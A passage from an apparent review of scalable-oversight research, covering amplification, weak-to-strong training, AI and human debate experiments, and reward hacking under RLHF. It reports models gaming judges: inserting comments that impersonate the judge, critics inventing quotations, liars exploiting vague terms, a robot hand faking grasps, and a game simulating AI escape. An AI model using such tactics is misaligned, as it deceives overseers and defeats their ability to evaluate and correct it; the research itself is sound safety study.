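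Each stage depends on the one before, so errors could accumulate. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly at each level, but the model still learned. They made the puzzles larger only once the model reached 85% accuracy on the current size. With amplification, the model learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as with ordinary supervised training, in which it sees the right answers.

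Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the scripted human, while supervised training needed tens of millions of right answers. At a minute each, a person would need 400 hours for 24,000 and about 80 years of full-time work for ten million. The amplified model still trained on a great many examples, but the network that imitated the script produced them. Amplification took about twice as much computing per question as supervised training.

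These results answer one doubt about amplification, whether training would still work when the model learns from a team that includes copies of itself and nobody supplies the right answers. It did work, at least when every question was split correctly and every look-up was accurate. It remained unknown whether people can split real questions this well.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

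By late 2023, language models were good enough to serve as both the overseer and the system being overseen. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked what happens if a weak overseer gets no help. They addressed the withheld-ability version of the worry, in which the overseer only has to bring out what the model already knows.

They first trained a small model on right answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on right answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

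(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on right answers − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then training on those labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A strong model that copied the weak model's mistakes would recover none of it.

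GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2, released in 2019. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions. The approach did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF. None of their improvements worked in every setting, and they concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

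The language-task results may have been too optimistic for two reasons. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing, with examples of the tasks done at the level the experiment was trying to bring out. There may be no such examples of superhuman work. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes and could learn to reproduce them, whereas GPT-4 was much less likely to have learned how a small model goes wrong.

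Later theory points to the same danger. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the strong model can do, which come mainly from the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to be accurate on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. If the strong model trains for too long, it starts to fit the weak model's errors. A developer without right answers to compare against would find it hard to know when to stop.

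### Weaker models as judges of debate

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, returned to ways of helping the judge. They compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, each question having two possible answers. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, and the judges were either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

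Debate beat consultancy throughout, but this was a fairly easy test because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, with nobody to contradict it. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than when they answer alone. When the questions were about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Letting the judge read the article helped even more.

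When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little to improve its accuracy. On the text questions, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when judging a debate between copies of itself than when answering alone. Debates with three rounds of argument produced no better results than debates with one.

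Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a developer would use it. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. The judge was about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Such a judge adds almost nothing, since one that always agreed would be right 84% of the time. With an opponent arguing the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. This is probably worthwhile in training, where rewarding a mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

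None of the models trained to debate for this study, and their earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor liars.

### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* based its estimates for chains of overseers on four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT had language models of different strengths play the games. They fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, and used the curves to estimate success across a 400-point gap in general ability.

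| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher success rate isn't comparable with the rates for the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in debate, while a random player would almost never win the others. Success generally fell as the overseen system got stronger, and in debate it levelled off near 50%.

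The games differed in which role gained more from greater ability. Better models made better judges of debate but weren't much more persuasive as debaters, since each faced an opponent arguing the other side. In the programming game, better models won more often as attackers and improved only slightly as overseers. The stronger attackers won more because they were more likely to produce a program that worked and contained a fault. They were no better at hiding their faults, which makes the result less alarming.

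The decline as the gap grows is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues ran single games and calculated the results of whole chains from them, assuming that the fitted lines continue and that each step is independent. The models also acted out escape or deception only because a prompt told them to.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

An experiment with more capable judges produced a clearer result in May 2026. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and another copy of it criticise the solution or agree with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy than the 2024 version, because the model never has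 to defend an answer it wouldn't have given.

The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, then averages the two. They chose it over plain accuracy because accuracy can reward a judge for approving everything. If 80% of solutions are right, such a judge is 80% accurate but never catches a mistake. Its macro-F1 is about 44%, the average of about 89% on the right solutions and zero on the wrong ones.

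| Debaters and judge | Problems | Change in score with debate | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
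| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates come from a review of cases where the judge reached the right verdict. The first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points on three pairings. The small changes on the other two could easily be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues explained the split with a two-part condition. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. Otherwise the judge has nothing to gain from the critique. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough, since this was true of the critic in all five pairings.

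Second, the judge has to check what the critic claims. If the critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge can find out whether that is true by working through the case, but it learns nothing by merely noting the concern. The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. Debate worked by passing the critic's judgement on to the judge, which mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. A single criticism was enough, as further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

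Five pairings are too few to establish the condition. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the results whether one matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. The critic's judgement also may not stay this useful in training. These critics weren't rewarded for winning, and when they were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one.

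### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A critic that does get rewarded for winning might behave very differently. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human rater with a model. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well.

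The task was competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The model being trained was a larger one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. It started slightly worse than the judge at the problems but soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress, but included them in the reward in only one run, for comparison.

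In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is right. If six votes are in favour, the model earns a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, and it improves at both roles together. The critic attacks the solution before the judge votes and receives whatever the solver loses, in this case 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
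|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. That gain of two percentage points is small, and it matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse and worse guide to which solutions were right. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. A developer without the right answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there, so a method that stays near its peak is much more useful.

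The baseline model used crude tricks, inserting comments into its solutions to impersonate the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The critic also learned some bad habits. Early on, it often conceded that a solution was right, as its instructions required, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the solver losing. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of 50 to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, hacking the judge is probably the default.

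They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics. In another test, a critic trained on the right answers learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the weak judge.

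The evidence that debate delays reward hacking is fairly strong for this task, but slower learning could account for some of the delay. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The size of the gain in peak accuracy is also less certain than their statistics suggest. They put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

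### Why the results disagree

One reason is that the judges needed different kinds of help. In the digit game and the 2024 questions about hidden articles, the debaters had evidence that the judge couldn't see, so an honest debater could help just by showing it. When the judge could already see everything, a debater had to supply better reasoning that the judge could follow. This second case is closer to the problem of overseeing a superhuman system, and its gains were the least reliable.

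How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. The digit experiments compared it only with showing the judge random pixels. In the 2024 experiments, debate easily beat a consultant who often had to defend a false answer, but it did little better than the judge working alone. With only the first comparison, the 2024 results would have looked like a clear success.

Better judges probably account for some of the improvement since then. In 2024, asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or made its verdicts worse. The judges that benefited from debate in 2026 almost always worked through the problem themselves. But the tasks and rules had also changed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

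The main benefit that Kenton and colleagues found in August 2026 was that the judge stayed reliable while the model was learning to exploit it. Tests without training can't detect this benefit. They also can't detect the main danger, which is that a critic that easily meets Elasky and colleagues' proposed condition before training may learn to mislead the judge when training rewards winning.

Even experiments with training have given different results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions, so training could improve little except persuasion.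 This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments also used different models and training methods, and Wells and colleagues had restricted how long their model could reason. Separating these causes would require an experiment that varies only the difficulty of the problems.

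## Experiments with people as judges and helpers

An experiment that uses a program as the judge can't show how easily a good liar would fool a person, or whether people can answer a hard question by dividing the parts among themselves. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers could start studying these questions without waiting for better AI. No model could yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. Such an experiment requires no machine learning, only skill in running careful studies of human behaviour.

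### The case for debates between people

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone points out the bias should become more accurate, while one who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed should become less accurate, because the debaters will learn to confirm them. If so, debate would work only with judges above some level of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it. Irving and Askell took some hope from research on forecasting, in which certain amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Perhaps researchers could find or train unusually good judges too.

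The experiments were meant to establish whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Even if honest debaters win most debates between beginners, practised liars might still beat them, so the experimenters should train the debaters and keep the ones who win.

The task also matters. The experimenters must know the right answer, while the judge must not know it and must find the wrong one plausible. The judge must also be able to check something. If only the debaters see the result of a coin toss, for instance, their arguments cannot help the judge determine it. Neither debater should be able to fit a complete proof into the space allowed, because the opponent would then make no difference. People also reveal that they are lying by their tone of voice or by taking longer to answer, and researchers learn nothing about AI when an honest debater wins for that reason.

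Irving and Askell had tried two tasks informally. One was a picture game like Christiano's, in which two debaters argued over whether a hidden image showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw a single pixel from each debater at the end. The honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell didn't put much weight on this result, because a judge could also have identified the honest debater by asking both to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one.

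In the other task, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. When they announced the paper, they said OpenAI was starting research of this kind and hiring social scientists to do it.

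### Passing a problem from person to person

Ought was already using people to test factored cognition, the idea behind amplification. In one experiment, listed as relay programming on Ought's *Factored Cognition* page, programmers took turns working on puzzles like those of Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming problems. Each had only a few minutes before handing the work to the next.

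The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. One Project Euler problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged into exactly five cubes. A programmer could spend their few minutes writing code that sorts the digits of a number, so that rearrangements of the same digits give the same result. The next could use this code to group cubes without working out why it helps. But somebody has to think of the sorting step, and may need to understand the whole problem to do so.

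*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a follow-up from 2020, had participants work on mathematics in the same way. In a comment on it, one participant recalled that a problem about primes clearly needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But one of the experimenters thought there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition in general. A relay can fail because the problem doesn't split into parts or because the participants split it badly, and the result looks the same in both cases.

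### Splitting up the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people do a task in pieces to having them check answers in pieces. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), even moderately interesting tasks had required enormous trees of subquestions. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and if an expert can already produce a good answer, there is little point in assembling one from pieces.

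The new experiments resembled debate. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters (about 110 words), so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each gave an answer, one honest and the other plausible but false. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and whenever their answers to a question differed, another judge chose between those answers in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review contained, because the rules guaranteed that quotations were accurate.

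More than 60 people took part, together working over 150 hours a week. Ought reported in October 2019 that it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably. The trees were still too large. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. To deal with this, Ought had the two experts agree on one path through the tree and concede the rest, which made the procedure even more like debate.

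Ought had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played to win, but participants instead found tricks that suited album reviews and these particular rules. Even Ought's own staff found it hard to think of anything more general. This matters for amplification, which relies on people knowing how to split a question. In the 2018 experiments with a scripted human, the programmers had scripted the right way to split each puzzle.

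### "Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time"

Ought's next experiment was simpler and produced quantitative results. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using a few subclaims, each supported by a quotation. A second expert added quotations to undermine that case.

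Each judge saw a single step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Ought didn't report how many people made them.

Ought compared three versions of each case. Judges saw the claim alone in the shortest version, the claim with quotations in the next, and the steps of the full case in the longest.

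| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of the full case | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures look better than they should because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. The judges disagreed so much that the result depended on this choice. Ought picked the method that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones rare. For the full case, this meant rejecting a claim if practically the lowest estimate for any step fell below 23%. When Ought instead required the median estimate to exceed 75%, accuracy was 55%, little better than chance.

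Ought concluded that people who each see only one step of an argument can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. I am a little more pessimistic about factored cognition, because it needs accuracy to stay steady or improve as trees get deeper.

Ought found no clear difference between showing judges the full case and showing them only the quotations, although some judges who saw the full case had slightly more text to read.

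Judges who accepted a false claim had usually failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and the second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to people in their twenties. Details throughout the review made their age clear, but no short quotation did. True claims were also hard to support with quotations when a reviewer spent two paragraphs showing that a film was unusual without saying so. Wei Dai had predicted something like this when he objected that people have knowledge they can use only when they see a whole task.

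Ought planned deeper trees and hoped eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. A reader later commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, asking whether it was the final update, since the results weren't very conclusive and there seemed to be nothing more recent.

### How dishonest debaters won at OpenAI

Ought's judges could have answered the questions in its experiments by reading a page of text. For its experiments of late 2019, reported in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI wanted harder questions that would still confuse a judge who had all the facts. It took them from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

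Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. At first the debaters wrote free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and the plan was for workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the debates. These workers tended to rush, but the debates also failed with very able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

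Barnes and colleagues then stopped trying to measure small improvements. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and liars to feel they were at a basic disadvantage. So they ran debates mostly among themselves, looked for how the liar had won, and changed the rules to prevent it.

| How the dishonest debater won | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Each new round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
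| Set the terms of the discussion, leaving the honest debater only to attack | Both present their own case at the same time, then both raise objections |
| Used vague words and settled their meaning later | Each can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate |
| Gave an argument too long or confusing for either debater to find the flaw | None |

Vague language was surprisingly hard to deal with. In one debate, the liar claimed that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total may not, because the escaped air no longer pushes any water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The liar used whichever meaning suited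 the objection. Explaining this to a judge within 250 characters is difficult, and the judge can't simply punish vague language, because honest debaters use it too.

Cross-examination stops the liar from choosing a definition to suit the objection. The honest debater asks a copy of the liar, saved at the moment of the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If it doesn't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends what a perfect debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class.

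Human debaters can't be copied the way models can, so they had to imitate the cross-examination rule. When one gave an unexpected answer when questioned, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back indefinitely.

Barnes ran into the last problem in the table while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she knew that the pipes had to squirt equally far if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one squirted further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano later generalised such cases into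 the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and colleagues didn't report how often judges were right under the final rules, so the only evidence that the rules help is a few worked examples. The failures are stronger evidence, because the liars were people with little practice, facing honest opponents who understood the subject equally well, and they still found several ways to win.

### Hiding the text from the judge

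Later experiments returned to reading comprehension, and their results seem contradictory at first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* before describing their own.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates in two studies, using difficult questions about long passages. Neither kind made human judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues reported a much better result in 2023, with judges doing better with debate than with consultancy. Their debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a text hidden from the judges. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and judges did better still when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive.

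Judges' access to the text probably explains much of the difference, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' model judges in 2024. It can't explain all of it, because Parrish and colleagues used very short debates and asked whether judges became more accurate, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which is easier to beat.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the judge couldn't see the text but a debater's opponent could quote from it, persuasiveness seems to have helped the honest side more. This was encouraging because an obvious fear was that more persuasive debaters would simply be better liars. The result may not hold when the judge has no text to rely on, as in the physics debates.

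### The 2026 study of 507 people

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a test that didn't depend on a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false one.

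The 507 participants were recruited online and split between five versions of the experiment. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions.

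Two other versions also began with a debate, followed by a discussion with other people or with two language models. Their results from before the discussion help check those of the main version.

| Version | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
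| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect, adjusted here for the number of comparisons. Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold.

The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who guess twice tend to drift back towards 50% without learning anything. Tossing a coin would also get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The second group is more reassuring because it started at 52% and still improved by 11 points, although that change, taken alone, could be chance. All three debate groups improved, and the consultancy group didn't. Debate probably helped these people, but by an uncertain amount, and they were still wrong about four times in ten.

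Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, with a p-value of 1.0, so the study doesn't establish that what people learned carried over.

Confident verdicts were more trustworthy. People who had read a debate on the question and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). Accuracy did not improve among people who discussed the question with each other, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. If this holds up, developers would do better to collect several independent verdicts than to convene a panel.

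Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was almost certainly not due to chance. Carro and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't assume a method that helps people will also help AI judges.

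This advice is sensible, but it doesn't mean that people judged these questions better. Most of the models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because the facts were in the models' training data. People had more to learn from the debaters. Carro and colleagues suggested this explanation, and it fits the earlier experiments with hidden texts. The questions required little multi-step reasoning, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them.

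### The missing test

None of these experiments trained debaters intensively to persuade a much less capable judge, which is the situation debate is meant for. Ought's dishonest experts and OpenAI's physics debaters were people, and the copies of Claude in the 2026 study were following a prompt. Khan and colleagues came closest by optimising for persuasiveness, but they did not reward a model over many thousands of debates for whatever persuaded a particular judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weak model judge in August 2026, it learned to invent quotations, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with human judges.

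Training AI debaters with human judges would be hard, because people can't give enough verdicts and a reward model would add errors of its own. Barnes and colleagues hoped to find debate rules that would defeat the most devious human liars, but they expected it would be very hard to gain confidence that the same rules would hold against debaters more skilled than any human.

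## What was observed in models trained on human ratings

Since 2017, developers have trained many models on human ratings without debate, amplification or other special help for the rater. If raters are easy to fool, some of these models should have learned to fool them.

### Christiano's forecast

The best-known forecast of this failure is Christiano's March 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it works well for any goal that someone can measure quickly. A system could learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can record how he votes. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because nobody has a score for that.

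Christiano expected easily measured goals to win out more and more. The police, for example, might suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. For a while people would notice such failures and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for anyone to do this unaided. Even then, people might never agree that something had gone wrong. His view was much the same in December 2021, when he told Filan that he expected the world to go gradually wrong while people understood less and less of what was happening.

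The post also forecasts systems that behave well in training because doing so gains them influence. Ratings can't provide much evidence about this, since such a system would earn the same ratings as a trustworthy one.

In replies to comments on the post, Christiano connected the first forecast more directly to ratings. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people by training them to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. But the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and the real problem might lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. A commenter, Carl Shulman, reminded Christiano of his own earlier warning that a system could get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering would involve earlier steps that hinted at it, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise.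 Two years earlier, a much simpler system had exploited a camera without tampering with it.

### The robot hand and the endless rally

OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Raters saw a flat image from one angle and couldn't tell how far apart the hand and the object were. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

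The robot didn't need to know about cameras or raters to learn this. Presumably it needed only some early attempts that happened to look like a grasp. The announcement gives no figures, so it's unclear how often raters were fooled or how long it took anyone to notice.

Christiano and colleagues reported a failure with a different cause in the same project. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. A program, rather than a human rater, made these comparisons using the real game score, so every judgement was right. But the reward model had learned only part of what the judgements implied, and the agent exploited what it had missed.

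Either failure produces a model with a high reward and poor behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues separated the causes by distinguishing the reward used in training, the ratings people actually give, and whether the output is correct.

| Cause of the failure | Training reward | Ratings from people | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model mispredicts raters | Rises | Fall, or don't improve | Falls, or doesn't improve |
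| The raters are wrong | Rises | Rise | Falls, or doesn't improve |

A developer can detect a bad reward model by showing people the finished output, but that doesn't help when the raters are wrong. Only rater error supports the worry that AI could outrun human evaluation, and identifying it requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters.

When raters judge poorly, the resulting agent may be plainly bad rather than convincing. In another game, Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips were too short and confusing for people to judge well.

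### Summaries that scored too well

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to language. Their models at OpenAI summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the reward model on nearly 65,000 comparisons.

In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries. Raters preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for their greater length. Cotra later cited the paper as the closest existing example of the research she was proposing.

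Stiennon and colleagues then tested the effect of optimising a model too strongly for the reward model's score. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with increasingly strong optimisation, and had people compare the results with the users' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the predicted ratings kept rising while the actual ratings fell. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people disliked.

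The worst summaries were absurd. The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics was a complaint about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. A summary about a landlord and a broken fridge used the same misspelled phrase, with the same three question marks and much the same swearing. The fault was in the reward model, because any rater would have seen that these summaries were bad, and the raters in the experiment did see it.

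### The penalty for straying from the starting model

To prevent this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model strayed from where it began. Write r for the reward model's score, p_new for the probability that the model in training gives to a summary, and p_start for the probability that the starting model gave it. The full reward is

R = r − β log(p_new / p_start),

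where β sets the strength of the penalty. The main runs used β = 0.05.

If the model writes a 40-token summary and gives each token twice the probability that the starting model did, the penalty is 0.05 × 40 × log 2, or about 1.4 points. To offset the penalty, the summary has to score at least 1.4 points more than one to which both models give the same probability. Under the reward model's formula, a 1.4-point lead corresponds to a prediction that a rater would prefer the summary about 80% of the time.

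The penalty keeps the model's output varied and similar to the summaries the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable. The strange summaries above would have been extremely unlikely under the starting model, so a strong enough penalty rules them out.

The penalty offers much less protection against raters' mistakes. For example, raters might overrate a confident tone that the starting model already uses in 5% of its summaries. A model that uses it in 95% makes each such summary 19 times more likely, but the penalty is only 0.05 × log 19, or about 0.15 points. If raters overrate the tone even slightly, the model will probably learn to use it.

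### When OpenAI's raters had the wrong idea of quality

Stiennon and colleagues had reason to check their raters. In an earlier OpenAI project, published by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, raters had favoured summaries that copied heavily from the original text. The model learned to copy, and the raters judged its summaries good while the researchers judged them fairly poor. At least by the researchers' standard, the raters had misjudged text that anyone could read.

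For the 2020 project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and stopped using the least accurate ones. They also had raters write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

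This is good evidence that careful management can correct raters' mistakes. But the researchers could manage the raters only because they could judge a summary of a short post themselves. If a model's work were too hard for the researchers as well, high agreement might only mean that everyone was making the same mistake.

### Judging summaries of unread books

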